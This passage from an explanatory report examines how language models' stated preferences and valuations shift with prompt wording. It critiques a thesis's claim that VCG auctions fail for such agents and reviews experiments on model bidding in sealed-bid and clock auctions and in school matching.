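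This kind of stability might not extend beyond gambles. A model can answer two prompts about the same gamble consistently by doing the same correct calculation both times, but no calculation gives the value of a harbour view or an interesting job.

In an earlier generation of models, the more capable ones sometimes showed more reversals. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024. One question gives the respondent $1,000 and offers a choice between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. It then gives the respondent $2,000 and offers a choice between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the safe option leaves $1,500, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option the first time and the gamble the second.

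On the six questions about preferences, larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus usually gave the typical human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, larger and newer models were more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Bini and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that training on human feedback makes models imitate human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find objectively correct answers.

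The conflict with the newer results is smaller than it looks. Bini and colleagues tested no dedicated reasoning models, and they used the original questions, which the models' training data probably discussed. The newer studies support only the claims that more capable models usually contradict themselves less when the format stays the same, and that reasoning often helps. They don't show that more capable models reverse their preferences less between tasks. The smallest of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested was the least sensitive to a change of task.

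### What could cause the reversals?

The gamble experiment left three explanations open. A model may focus on payoffs when pricing, use separate methods for the two questions (choosing cautiously but pricing by average winnings), or recognize the famous experiments.

The idea of separate methods fits well with rankings that are transitive within each prompt but differ between prompts, because each method can be coherent on its own. It also explains why more reasoning narrowed the gap in the gamble experiment, since a model that calculated average winnings for both questions would have no gap. But careful calculation should also reduce the influence of a large prize, so the effect of reasoning is consistent with both explanations.

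Recognition could explain the human-like answers that Bini and colleagues found, but it is a less convincing explanation for the results of *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. That paper used gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them, and conversational models were still sensitive to the wording. The models might, however, have learned from their training text how people usually choose and applied this to new problems.

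*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) isolates this kind of imitation by using two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana. The prompt describes them as worth exactly the same, but adds that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In another version, people prefer the Tana. The model then chooses between a lottery and a safe sum in one of the currencies. Since the currencies don't exist, the model can't be repeating a published result about them. If its choices favour whichever currency people supposedly prefer, it is probably copying the preference described in the prompt.

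A single experiment could separate the three explanations for the gamble reversals by changing one thing at a time. The first change would make the safe bet slightly better on average, for example by offering an 80% chance of $10 (worth $8.00 on average) against a 30% chance of $24 (worth $7.20). A model that prices by average winnings would then price the safe bet higher, which would remove the reversal, while a model that gives too much weight to the prize could still price the long shot higher.

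The second change would turn the bets into an unfamiliar problem, such as a choice between two salvage contracts with unusual sums. The third would keep that problem but replace the money with another prize, such as hours of computing time, while still asking for a price in dollars. In people, non-cash prizes made reversals less common.

| Change | Attention to payoffs | Separate methods | Recognition |
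|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet slightly better on average | Reversal can remain | Reversal disappears | Reversal remains |
| Unfamiliar problem | Reversal remains | Reversal remains | Reversal shrinks |
| Unfamiliar problem with a prize other than money | Reversal shrinks | Reversal remains | Little reversal left to shrink |

The gamble experiment already included some pairs in which one bet had a modestly higher average value, so its data might allow a partial version of the first test. More than one explanation could also apply to the same model, or different explanations to different models, so pooling the models would make it harder to tell which explanations are right.

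### Are stated preferences evidence of a model's interests?

Some researchers study models' preferences as possible evidence of what would be good or bad for the models themselves, if anything would. Wang and colleagues give AI welfare as one motive for their work, but they use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose, and they take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status.

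If an irrelevant change to the prompt reverses a model's stated preference between answering question A and question B, neither statement is good evidence about which would be better for the model. Someone who wanted to act on any interests it has would not know which statement to follow. Calling one prompt neutral doesn't solve the problem, because the bare question also affects the ranking. The reversal doesn't show that the model has no interests, since people with real interests also reverse their choices.

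This problem could affect some striking claims about models' values. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, but in their five models, human life and self-preservation were among the areas where rankings depended most on the task. The ratio of two outcomes' utilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks, which wouldn't reverse a ten-to-one preference. For about a tenth of outcome pairs, however, the ratio changed more than twentyfold on average across the models, although ratios can change greatly when one of the utilities is close to zero.

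A preference would be better evidence of a stable ranking if it survived changes of wording, task and stated identity, and if the model acted on it even when that meant giving something up. The questioner should also let the model answer that it has no preference, because a forced choice can record a preference where the model would otherwise report none. Mahajan and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that neutral answers were common enough to change the results substantially.

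Even a preference that passed all these tests would need interpreting. For example, training can give a model a stable habit of recommending its developer's products. That habit would predict the model's choices under every prompt, but it wouldn't show that the recommendations benefit the model. Wang and colleagues couldn't test where the shared preferences came from because they had no access to the models from before the final stages of training.

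## Does a truthful auction fail when valuations depend on the prompt?

Auction theory assumes each bidder has a fixed valuation, but a language model's valuation can change with its prompt. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) concludes that the VCG mechanism is no longer strategy-proof for such agents, because under some prompts at least one of them could gain by misreporting its valuation (Theorem 5.2).

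The proof depends on a sign error, and with the correct sign the theorem is false. In a VCG auction, an agent still does best by reporting the valuation it holds under its actual prompt. But a different prompt can change the auction's result, and the new result may be worse for the principal and for the participants as a group.

### Why honesty is best for any fixed valuation

A VCG mechanism asks each participant to report a value for every possible outcome. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others. It is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates their contributions to 1961–1973.

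Suppose two firms are planning a joint conference and must choose venue A or venue B. Each sends an agent to report what the venues are worth to it, in thousands of dollars. Agent 1 values A at 10 and B at 6. Agent 2 values A at 5 and B at 0. The totals are 15 for A and 6 for B, so the mechanism chooses A. Agent 1 must pay for any loss its report causes Agent 2. Here it pays nothing, because A would have been chosen on Agent 2's report alone. If Agent 1's report had led to B, Agent 2 would have lost 5, and Agent 1 would have paid 5.

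Agent 2's report therefore sets the prices Agent 1 faces, with A free and B at 5. Agent 1 can't change these prices. The mechanism uses Agent 1's own report only to choose the venue with the greater reported value after subtracting the price. If Agent 1 reports honestly, it gets venue A and a benefit of 10. A lie either makes no difference or gets it B, with a benefit of 6 − 5 = 1.

The general proof is just as short. Let v(x) be an agent's value for outcome x, let V(x) be the total value the other participants report for x, and let M be the largest total the others could have had from any outcome. The agent's charge is M − V(x), so its benefit is

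v(x) − (M − V(x)) = v(x) + V(x) − M

The agent's report has no effect on M. The agent's payoff is therefore highest at the outcome with the largest v(x) + V(x), and the mechanism chooses this outcome if the agent reports honestly. No other report can give the agent a higher payoff, whatever the other agents report.

Nisan gives essentially this proof in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*. Nisan also shows that M can be replaced by any amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. That changes how much the agent pays, but not which report is best.

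The proof takes v as given, whether a firm reached its figures through months of planning or a model produced them in response to one line of its prompt.

### Guo's argument

Guo describes an agent by its model, the prompts it might receive, and a rule that assigns each prompt a valuation or a probability distribution over valuations. The proof follows, with the outcomes renamed to match the conference example.

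1. The agent has a preference reversal. It values A above B under one prompt and B above A under another.
2. The other participants' valuations are such that the mechanism chooses A if the agent reports its first valuation and B if it reports its second.
3. The agent has received the first prompt, so the first valuation is its actual one. Its benefit is the value of the outcome minus the payment.
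4. The others also prefer A to B, by slightly more than the agent does.
5. The agent then gains by reporting the valuation it would have had under the other prompt.

It is reasonable to assume a reversal for some models, since Ford and colleagues found a few reversals in dollar valuations of ordinary purchases. Contrary to what the proof suggests, the definition of the agent doesn't imply a reversal, since a model with the same valuation under every prompt would also fit the definition. This is a minor fault, because the theorem is explicitly about agents whose preferences depend on the prompt.

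The much stranger conclusion is that the agent supposedly profits by forcing B on the whole group, even though everyone, including the agent, prefers A. A rule that charges people for the harm they cause should make this expensive.

### The sign of the payment

Guo's proof subtracts a payment of V(x) − M from the agent's value. The standard payment is M − V(x), as in Nisan and in *Algorithmic Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Bonn. With the sign reversed, an agent that lowers the others' total value by 5 receives 5 when it should pay 5.

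Suppose Agent 1 would value A at 5 and B at 12 under another prompt. Its actual valuation is still 10 for A and 6 for B. The table compares an honest report with a report of the other valuation.

| | Honest report (A 10, B 6) | Other prompt's valuation (A 5, B 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported value of A | 15 | 10 |
| Total reported value of B | 6 | 12 |
| Venue chosen | A | B |
| Agent 1's actual value for that venue | 10 | 6 |
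| Standard charge | 0 | 5 |
| **Benefit with the standard charge** | **10** | **1** |
| Charge with the sign reversed | 0 | −5 |
| **Benefit with the sign reversed** | **10** | **11** |

With the reversed sign, misreporting gains 1. With the standard charge, it loses 9.

The argument also fails with any other choice of numbers. Let D be the amount by which the agent actually prefers A to B, and α the amount by which the others do. In the example, D is 4 and α is 5. If the sign of the charge is reversed, switching from A to B changes the agent's benefit by α − D, so misreporting benefits the agent whenever α is larger than D. With the standard charge, the change is −D − α. This is positive only if the others prefer B by more than the agent prefers A, but then B has the higher total and the mechanism would have chosen it after an honest report.

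The printed formula would be correct if it gave an amount that the agent *receives*, which is added to its value. The error probably comes from confusing this with the convention in which the agent pays the amount and it is subtracted. The error matters because the proof explicitly calculates the agent's gain from the wrong combination of value and payment.

With the sign of the payment reversed, truthful bidding also fails for people whose valuations don't depend on a prompt. In a second-price auction, the winner would get the item and also receive the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $1 and faces a rival bid of $8 could bid $9, win the painting and receive $8, for a total benefit of $9. Every bidder would want to win, however high they had to bid. The proof therefore shows that people will misreport if a mechanism pays them to harm others, and this result doesn't depend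 on prompts.

### Could a corrected theorem still hold?

Guo states the theorem for "any payment scheme", which is broader than the formula in the proof. Many payment schemes do reward misreporting. In Nisan's two examples from a single-item auction, everyone exaggerates if the winner pays nothing, and everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them if the winner pays their own bid. But these schemes fail for ordinary bidders too, and they aren't VCG mechanisms, which all make honest reporting the best strategy.

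In a strategy-proof auction, having two possible valuations gives an agent no extra opportunity to gain by misreporting, because the general definition of strategy-proofness already covers this case. As Novikov states it, honesty must be at least as good as misreporting for every type an agent might have, every false type it might report and every combination of the other agents' types. A type is the private information that determines an agent's preferences, so Agent 1 under its first prompt and Agent 1 under its second are two types.

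We have already checked the first type. If Agent 1 has the second prompt and values A at 5 and B at 12, an honest report gets it B at a price of 5, for a benefit of 7. Reporting the first valuation instead would get it A for free, for a benefit of only 5. Agent 1 therefore does best by reporting honestly under both prompts, although its honest report depends on which prompt it has.

In discussing the theorem, Guo also makes the stronger claim that honest reporting can be "strictly dominated", which would mean that some misreport does better whatever the others report. The proof constructs only one set of reports by the others, and the claim fails even with the reversed sign. If Agent 2 values both venues at 0, Agent 1 pays nothing either way, and misreporting gets it a venue worth 6 instead of the one worth 10 that it would get by reporting honestly.

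The construction also allows any valuations for the other agents, but they can only have valuations that some available prompt would produce. If Agent 2 is indifferent between the venues under every prompt it could receive, no prompt gives it the preference for A that the proof needs. A repaired proof would therefore need an assumption about the range of available prompts as well as a new payment rule.

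Guo's informal argument for the theorem is that VCG rewards an agent according to its true valuation, and that no such valuation exists if it depends on the prompt. But the proof takes the agent's valuation under its actual prompt as its "actual" valuation, and measures the gain from misreporting against that. If the agent had no true valuation, no report could be honest or dishonest, and the question of whether honesty is the better strategy would have no answer. Either way, the argument doesn't establish that lying is profitable.

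The thesis illustrates the theorem with a compliance assistant that serves a financial institution, its regulators and its auditors. The institution wants lenient interpretations of the rules, the regulators want strict ones, and the auditors want reproducible ones. One language model represents all three, with a different prompt for each.

Different valuations are appropriate here because the prompts describe different principals. A VCG mechanism would treat them as three participants, even though the same model represented each one. A preference reversal would occur if the regulators' agent ranked two interpretations differently after someone paraphrased its instructions. Guo also imagines the institution supplying the prompts for queries from the other parties. That would be a serious problem, but it involves one party controlling another's agent rather than an agent misreporting its own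 valuation.

### The limits Guo attaches to the theorem

Guo says that the theorem applies to VCG, not to every mechanism. The proof requires only that a bad assignment of prompts exists, so such assignments may be rare, and VCG may perform tolerably well in practice. The theorem also assumes that agents know their own valuations under the prompts they receive. If they don't, a weaker guarantee might still be possible, such as that honesty is the best strategy on average, given an agent's beliefs about the others. The theorem doesn't cover randomised mechanisms with equivalent payoffs, or the obviously strategy-proof mechanisms that Guo recommends instead.

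These limits are too small a concession. With the standard charge, misreporting is unprofitable under every assignment of prompts, so there are no bad assignments whose frequency matters.

The practical advice that follows from them is more defensible. Guo considers VCG unsafe when nobody can limit the prompts a hostile party might use. This is sensible, but for a reason outside the theorem: someone who controls an agent's prompt can change what it honestly reports, and so change the outcome, without the agent having a motive to lie.

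Random variation in the answers does not restore the theorem either. The thesis handles a model whose valuation varies from call to call by treating whichever valuation it draws as the actual one, so the proof that honesty is best applies to each draw. But if Agent 1 draws its first valuation half the time and its second the other half, the choice of venue is random, with even odds.

### An honest report can still lead to the wrong outcome

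In a VCG auction, each participant does best to report honestly, and when everyone does, the auction chooses the outcome with the greatest total value, which economists call efficient. When valuations depend on the prompt, honest reporting is still each participant's best strategy, but the auction may not choose the efficient outcome, because it can only add up the values it receives.

Suppose Agent 1's second valuation, 5 for A and 12 for B, is what its firm would reach after careful thought, while the first, 10 for A and 6 for B, came from a hastily worded prompt. With the hasty prompt, the agent reports the first valuation in good faith and the auction chooses A. The table shows what each result is worth under the firm's considered valuation.

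| | Hasty prompt: venue A | Careful prompt: venue B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Firm 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Firm 1's payment | 0 | 5 |
| Benefit to Firm 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Benefit to Firm 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Auction revenue | 0 | 5 |
| **Total value** | **10** | **12** |

The hasty prompt reduces the total from 12 to 10, and Firm 1 loses 2. Firm 2 gains 5, so it has a reason to want Firm 1's agent to keep the hasty prompt.

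The VCG proof explains why Firm 1 loses. It shows that no report can serve the firm better than its considered valuation, so an agent that reports anything else, even sincerely, can leave the firm worse off but never better off. The agent honestly reports the valuation it formed, but that valuation misstates what the firm wants, and no payment rule in the VCG family can reveal the mismatch.

This verdict requires a standard for judging the reported valuation. For an assigned valuation, the standard is the stated number, and for a delegated one, it is what the principal would say on reflection. If the model is expressing its own valuation, there may be no reason to favour one prompt over the other. The efficient outcome then depends on the prompt too. Venue A is efficient by the model's first valuation, with a total of 15 against 6 for B, and B is efficient by its second, with 12 against 10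 for A.

### How much does an unstable valuation cost?

A preference reversal doesn't necessarily change the outcome. If Agent 2 valued A at 20 instead of 5, the auction would choose A under both of Agent 1's prompts. The outcome can also change without a reversal. Suppose Agent 1 always prefers A, valuing it at 10, but its value for B rises from 6 under one prompt to 9 under another. If Agent 2 values A at 0 and B at 2, the total for B rises from 8 to 11 while the total for A stays at 10, so the auction switches from A to B. The many changes in dollar valuations that Ford and colleagues recorded could therefore affect an auction's outcome, including those that left the model's ranking unchanged.

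The same is true of a second-price auction for one item. If the principal values the item at 10, but the agent values it at 7 because of an unlucky prompt wording, the error matters only when the highest rival bid is between 7 and 10. The principal then misses a gain, and the item goes to someone who values it less.

The average loss depends on how often the highest rival bid falls in that gap. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, a bid of 10 gains 2.50 on average. A bid of 7 reduces this by about 0.23, or 9%. Within this range the loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error to 1.50 would quarter the loss, to about 2%. Overbidding by 3 loses as much as underbidding by 3.

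If the rival bid is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 7 to 13, a bid of 10 gains 0.75 on average, while a bid of 7 never wins and so gains nothing. The error that was nearly harmless in the previous auction eliminates the whole gain in this one. Unstable valuations do the most damage when competing bids are close to the item's value, just as wording most easily changes a model's choice when the options are nearly tied.

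The principal's loss is also limited. In a second-price auction, it can't exceed the error in the bid, which is 3 in this example. In a VCG auction with many outcomes, if each value the agent reports is wrong by at most e, the principal can lose at most 2e. The loss can reach 2e when the agent undervalues the best outcome by e and overvalues another by e. These limits are useful only if someone can estimate the error, and the prompt that causes it contains no sign of it.

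### When the proof itself stops working

The proof that agents do best by reporting their values truthfully assumes that an agent's value for an outcome stays the same when prices and other participants' reports change. Some kinds of prompt dependence violate this assumption.

A truthful auction can fail when an agent's valuation responds to the price. Agent 1 originally values B at 6 and faces a price of 5 for it. Suppose the agent treats this price as a sign of quality and raises its value for B to 16. It now prefers B, with a benefit of 11, to A, with a benefit of 10. But the auction chooses A based on the agent's earlier report, which was honest when made but no longer leads to the outcome the agent prefers.

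Models can react to prices in this way. In the hotel study described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes favoured higher prices for their own sake. The quasi-linear formula doesn't describe such an agent, because in that formula a higher price only subtracts from the benefit.

Messages from other participants can have a similar effect. They can enter an agent's prompt in a negotiation or an auction with several rounds, but not in a single round of sealed bids, where each agent reports before seeing the others' reports. If Agent 2 writes that venue B flooded last spring, Agent 1 has a good reason to lower its value for B. But Agent 1's valuation may also change if Agent 2 merely repeats that A is wonderful, which adds no information about the venues.

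The standard proof assumes private values, meaning that each participant's value depends only on their own information. Economists have studied interdependent values, where a participant's value also depends on what others know. Nisan warns that most of the chapter's results no longer hold in that case.

One example is an auction for bonds, where a bond is worth the same to every buyer but nobody knows the amount in advance. Suppose three bidders estimate a bond's value at 10, 9 and 2, and it is really worth the average, 7. If they all bid their estimates in a second-price auction, the first bidder wins, pays 9 and loses 2. Bidding the estimate is no longer the best policy, because winning is a sign that the estimate was too high. Sensible bidders allow for this "winner's curse" by bidding less.

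This theory treats each message from another agent as evidence about the item's value and assumes that the bidder interprets it correctly. A model that reacts to the facts in those messages fits the theory, but one that reacts to their tone or repetition does not.

The wording of the auction's instructions can also shift an agent's valuation. If this happens once, before the agent reports, honest reporting is still best under the shifted valuation. That is no longer guaranteed if the wording changes partway through, for instance when a second round describes the venues in new terms. A report that was honest in the first round may then commit the agent to a venue it no longer prefers.

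Wording also complicates comparisons between mechanisms. Auction designers often rely on the revelation principle. In one version, if a procedure gives every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then a mechanism that asks participants for their private information can achieve the same outcome and make honesty their best strategy. As Nisan explains, the new mechanism simulates what the participants would have done in the original procedure. This requires them to have the same valuations in both.

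The gamble experiment gives a reason to doubt this for language models. One procedure might ask an agent to choose between options in several rounds, and its simplified replacement might ask the agent to price each option. An agent that chooses one gamble but prices the other higher could have a consistent valuation within each procedure. Replacing one procedure with the other could still change the outcome.

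### Valuations that change in economic theory

Economists haven't always treated valuations as fixed from the start. Guo presents the theorem as a formal version of an existing impossibility result about types that arise within the process, and attributes that result to Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki's survey *Information in Mechanism Design* (2005). The survey covers how participants acquire private information and how well mechanisms cope with uncertainty about it. In earlier work on information acquisition, Bergemann and Välimäki proved a result that favours VCG.

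That result appears in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2002), which studies participants who can secretly gather information before an auction. With private values, the VCG mechanism gives participants the right incentive to gather information and then selects the efficient outcome given what they have learned. No mechanism can do both in general when values are common, as in the bond auction.

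The conference example shows why the private-value result holds. If Firm 1 replaces the hasty prompt with the careful one, its benefit rises from 5 to 7 and the total value rises from 10 to 12. The firm would therefore pay up to 2 for the better prompt, which is also what the improvement is worth to everyone together. The two gains are equal because an agent's benefit under the VCG formula is the total value minus an amount it can't influence.

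This result is useful for a principal using a language model. Repeated calls, a longer interview or a human check have costs similar to those of gathering information, and VCG gives the principal an incentive to pay them when they are worth paying. But the principal has to know that the first answer may be unreliable. A principal that mistakes a hasty valuation for a considered one has no reason to pay for further checks.

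Information can also arrive while a mechanism is running. A firm renting computing time might learn in March that a project is cancelled, which lowers the value of its April booking. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends VCG to such settings by basing payments on each participant's marginal contribution, the difference their presence makes to total value. Participants with independent private values then have reason to report honestly and to keep taking part, whatever has happened so far.

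This theory comes closer to describing an agent whose valuation changes, but it assumes that valuations change because participants have learned something. When the project is cancelled, the new valuation is better than the old one, and the mechanism should use it. If the valuation falls because someone has rephrased the firm's instructions, the old one may have been just as good or better. In both cases the mechanism receives a revised report, which doesn't show why the valuation changed.

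Guo leaves prompts that drift during a procedure as an open problem. It is difficult partly because it is unclear what a solution should achieve. A mechanism could follow every change in an agent's valuation, or it could try to serve the principal's considered valuation throughout. The dynamic VCG mechanism follows the changes for agents who learn over time. Serving the considered valuation would require a way to tell whether a change came from new information or only from new wording.

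## Do simpler auction and matching rules help?

Guo proposes dealing with unstable preferences by replacing VCG with obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanisms, which make it easier to see that honesty is the best strategy. In experiments, simpler rules and clearer explanations helped several language models bid and rank honestly, but the prompts stated what each option was worth. A simpler rule doesn't help an agent that misjudges an option's value, and an auction with a rising price can make that problem worse.

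### A sealed bid and a rising clock

Someone who values an item at $10 should bid $10 in a second-price sealed-bid auction, but to see that bidding $13 is no better, they have to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. If they instead compare the worst result of bidding $10 (gaining nothing) with the best result of bidding $13 (getting the item for free, a gain of $10), the $13 bid wrongly looks better.

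An ascending clock auction avoids this problem. The price starts at zero and rises in steps, and at each price every remaining bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. An honest bidder who values the item at $10 stays while the price is below $10 and then leaves. Apart from small effects of the price steps, honest bidders get the same result as in the sealed auction.

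- At a price of $6, leaving gains nothing. Staying, with a plan to leave at $10, also gains nothing at worst, and it might win the item at a profit.
- At a price of $10, leaving gains nothing. Staying can only lead to paying $10 or more, so it gains nothing at best.

The economist Shengwu Li introduced the idea of obviously strategy-proof (OSP) mechanisms in 2017. A clock auction is OSP because, at every price, the worst result of honest play is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. Li also found that people bid honestly more often in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions.

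OSP may not be the main reason people make fewer bidding errors in clock auctions. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, points out that the clock also breaks the problem into small comparisons. Leaving now and leaving one step later produce different results only if the last rival drops out in between. In a 2022 experiment, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock carry it out. This auction isn't OSP, but it removed about half the difference in bidding errors between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which bidders could see their rivals leave. Letting people decide at each price, the feature that makes the clock OSP, removed only another 12% of the difference, which was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40% of it.

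OSP can also be a poor measure of difficulty. Zhang notes that if White has a winning strategy in chess, then chess is OSP for White. The worst result of following that strategy is a win, and no other strategy can do better, but this doesn't help a player find the winning strategy.

### Guo's guarantee

Guo's Theorem 5.3 limits how often a language model will depart from honest play in an OSP mechanism. It gives the violation rate ε as

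ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂, with ε₂ ≤ Tσ²/δ²

The first term, ε₁, covers reasoning errors, where the model misses the best action even though it only has to look a short way ahead to find it. The second, ε₂, is the chance that a shift in valuation caused by the prompt reverses a decision. T is the number of decisions, σ is the size of the shift, and δ is the smallest margin by which honest play beats the alternative.

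The formula for ε₂ comes from Chebyshev's inequality. Under this inequality, a random quantity with standard deviation σ falls δ or more from its average with probability at most σ²/δ². Over T decisions, the risk is at most T times as large.

This doesn't give OSP the advantage over VCG that Guo claims. Every OSP mechanism is strategy-proof, because if the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying, lying can never help. So any unstable preferences that defeated strategy-proofness would also defeat OSP. Guo also holds the two to different standards. Under Theorem 5.2, VCG fails if misreporting helps under even one assignment of prompts, while under Theorem 5.3, OSP passes if violations are rare.

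The bound also can't be applied to the clock auction, the standard example of an OSP mechanism. The worst result of staying and the result of leaving are both zero, so the margin δ is zero, and the formula divides by δ. If we instead measured the margin as the distance between the price and the bidder's value, a price rising in 50-cent steps would always come within 25 cents of the value at some point. Guo's design rule requires σ to be at most 5% of δ, so it would allow the valuation to shift by little more than a cent.

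Guo estimated both terms for four models from 2023 and 2024, using 500 games from GTBench, a test suite of board, card, auction and negotiation games.

| Model | Reasoning errors (ε₁) | Prompt reversals (ε₂) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.138 | 0.019 | 0.157 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.112 | 0.015 | 0.127 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.176 | 0.031 | 0.207 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.193 | 0.027 | 0.220 |

Guo says these totals apply when there are at most ten decisions and σ/δ is at most 0.05. Those limits cap the reversal term at 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, but the figures for Llama and Mixtral are higher. The excess is one to three games in 500, so it could be chance.

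All four reversal rates are also far too high for the stated ratio, which is a more serious problem. If σ is 5% of δ, reversing a decision takes a shift of at least 20 standard deviations, which would essentially never happen if shifts follow a bell curve. With ten decisions, reversal rates of 2 to 3% would require σ to be about a third of δ. The bound would then be 10 × (1/3)², or about 1.1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

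Reasoning errors make up 85 to 88% of each total, so the figure of 0.157 for GPT-4 mostly measures how often an old model played games badly and is little evidence of unstable preferences. Guo gives no corresponding figure for VCG.

Guo's method for building an OSP mechanism also leaves much of the problem unsolved, because it works only for agents whose reversals don't affect any decision. The method is to offer agents tasks at set prices and then check that accepting is at least as good as rejecting under every admissible prompt. An agent that values a task above its price under one prompt and below it under another fails this check.

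### Testing the clock on language models

Zhu and colleagues provide much better evidence on whether simpler designs help. They chose four models that could follow the rules but still made mistakes, and stated each bidder's value in the prompt. Three copies of a model competed in each auction. In the clock auction, the price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders didn't learn when others left. The table shows the average difference between a model's bid or exit price and its value.

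| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models bid too little on average in the sealed auction, whereas people usually bid too much. The clock auction brought every model's bids closer to its value, though only slightly for Gemini. Some sealed bids were off by $10 to $20, and these large errors mostly disappeared in the clock auction.

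The models' written plans suggest a cause. The most common plan in the sealed auction was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price auctions, so it seems to have applied the same habit to both. Bidders can't apply this habit in the clock auction because they never name a price.

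Zhu and colleagues didn't test a version in which models submit a sealed bid and then watch a clock carry it out, so we don't know whether OSP itself helped the models or the improvement came mostly from smaller comparisons, as Zhang argues it does for people.

They also tested deferred acceptance, a common way to assign students to schools. Students apply to their first choices, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choices until the rejections stop. Students do best by ranking schools honestly, because a rejection doesn't hurt their chances elsewhere. The prompt stated each student's true ranking, but the models still put an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order.

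In an OSP version, students say one at a time whether a particular school is their favourite of those left, and are assigned to it if they say yes. Such a version exists only for certain patterns of school priorities. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors in this version, and Gemma made three in 210 decisions. Claude made 16 in 194, and in 13 of them it turned down its favourite school. These rates are shares of decisions, while the 4.2% is a share of pairs that were misordered, so we can't tell whether the OSP version reduced mistakes.

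### Explanations that helped and prompts that hurt

A short explanation can be enough to help, without changing the rules. For the auction, Zhu and colleagues added the statement "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." For school matching, they explained that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate". Other prompts laid out the possible outcomes, asked the model to think about its rivals, or gave it a personality. The table gives averages across the four models.

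| Added text | Average size of bid error | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.16–3.20 | 4.2% |
| Why honesty is safe | $1.95 | 0.2% |
| The possible outcomes | $1.29 | 1.7% |
| "What will the others do?" | $3.93 | 5.1% |
| "What do they expect you to do?" | $3.87 | 9.1% |
| "Think one step ahead" | Not tested | 7.8% |
| A risk-averse persona | $4.71 | About 19% |

The safety explanation nearly eliminated ranking errors. Its effect on bids was statistically significant when tested alone, but not after correcting for all 20 prompts in the auction study. The same was true of the prompt that laid out the possible outcomes.

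Prompts that asked for more strategic thinking often made the models play worse. Neither mechanism requires participants to predict what others will do, so these prompts gave the models reasons to abandon a strategy that was already best. Gemma's ranking errors rose from 2.6% to 14.3% when the prompt asked what others expected of it. Gemini's rankings, however, improved slightly with both questions about other participants.

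As noted earlier, a cautious accountant and a gambler should both bid their assigned value, but giving the models personas affected their bids. The risk-averse persona made all four models bid less accurately, and a risk-seeking one led Claude to bid $8.40 too much on average.

Asking a model to consider the worst case for each possible bid had no clear effect on bids overall, although mentions of the worst case rose from 2% to 43% of plans. This isn't surprising, because every sealed bid up to the item's value has the same worst case, a gain of zero. Comparing worst cases therefore gives no reason to prefer a bid of $10 to a bid of $7.

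The models' written plans were also a poor guide to whether a prompt had worked. Bids improved when the prompt explained why honesty was safe, but none of the 600 plans repeated that explanation. A company testing a new auction format should therefore check the actual bids.

### Stronger models and a costly rewording

These aids could barely improve the bids of stronger models. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average error in the ordinary sealed auction was 3 cents. Many of these models' plans included a formal argument that honest bidding is best.

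The models could still misread an unusual description. One prompt explained the second-price rule using a "price to win", the highest bid from anyone else. A bidder who bid more than this price would win and pay it. This is the same auction, but the new wording raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT models were unaffected.

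Sonnet 5's errors came from planning for the wrong kind of auction. It correctly derived the best strategy for a first-price auction with three bidders, which is to bid two-thirds of the item's value, but that strategy didn't apply here. The wording of the instructions also affected its bidding in the clock auction. Under the standard instructions, it dropped out an average of 49 cents from its value, or about one step of the clock. Under instructions written for auctions in which bidders' values are related, the average was $2.12.

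Because the prompt stated the item's value each time, these are errors of strategy, not unstable valuations. A capable model can bid badly after a harmless rewording even when the prompt gives the item's exact value.

### Matching and bargaining between agents

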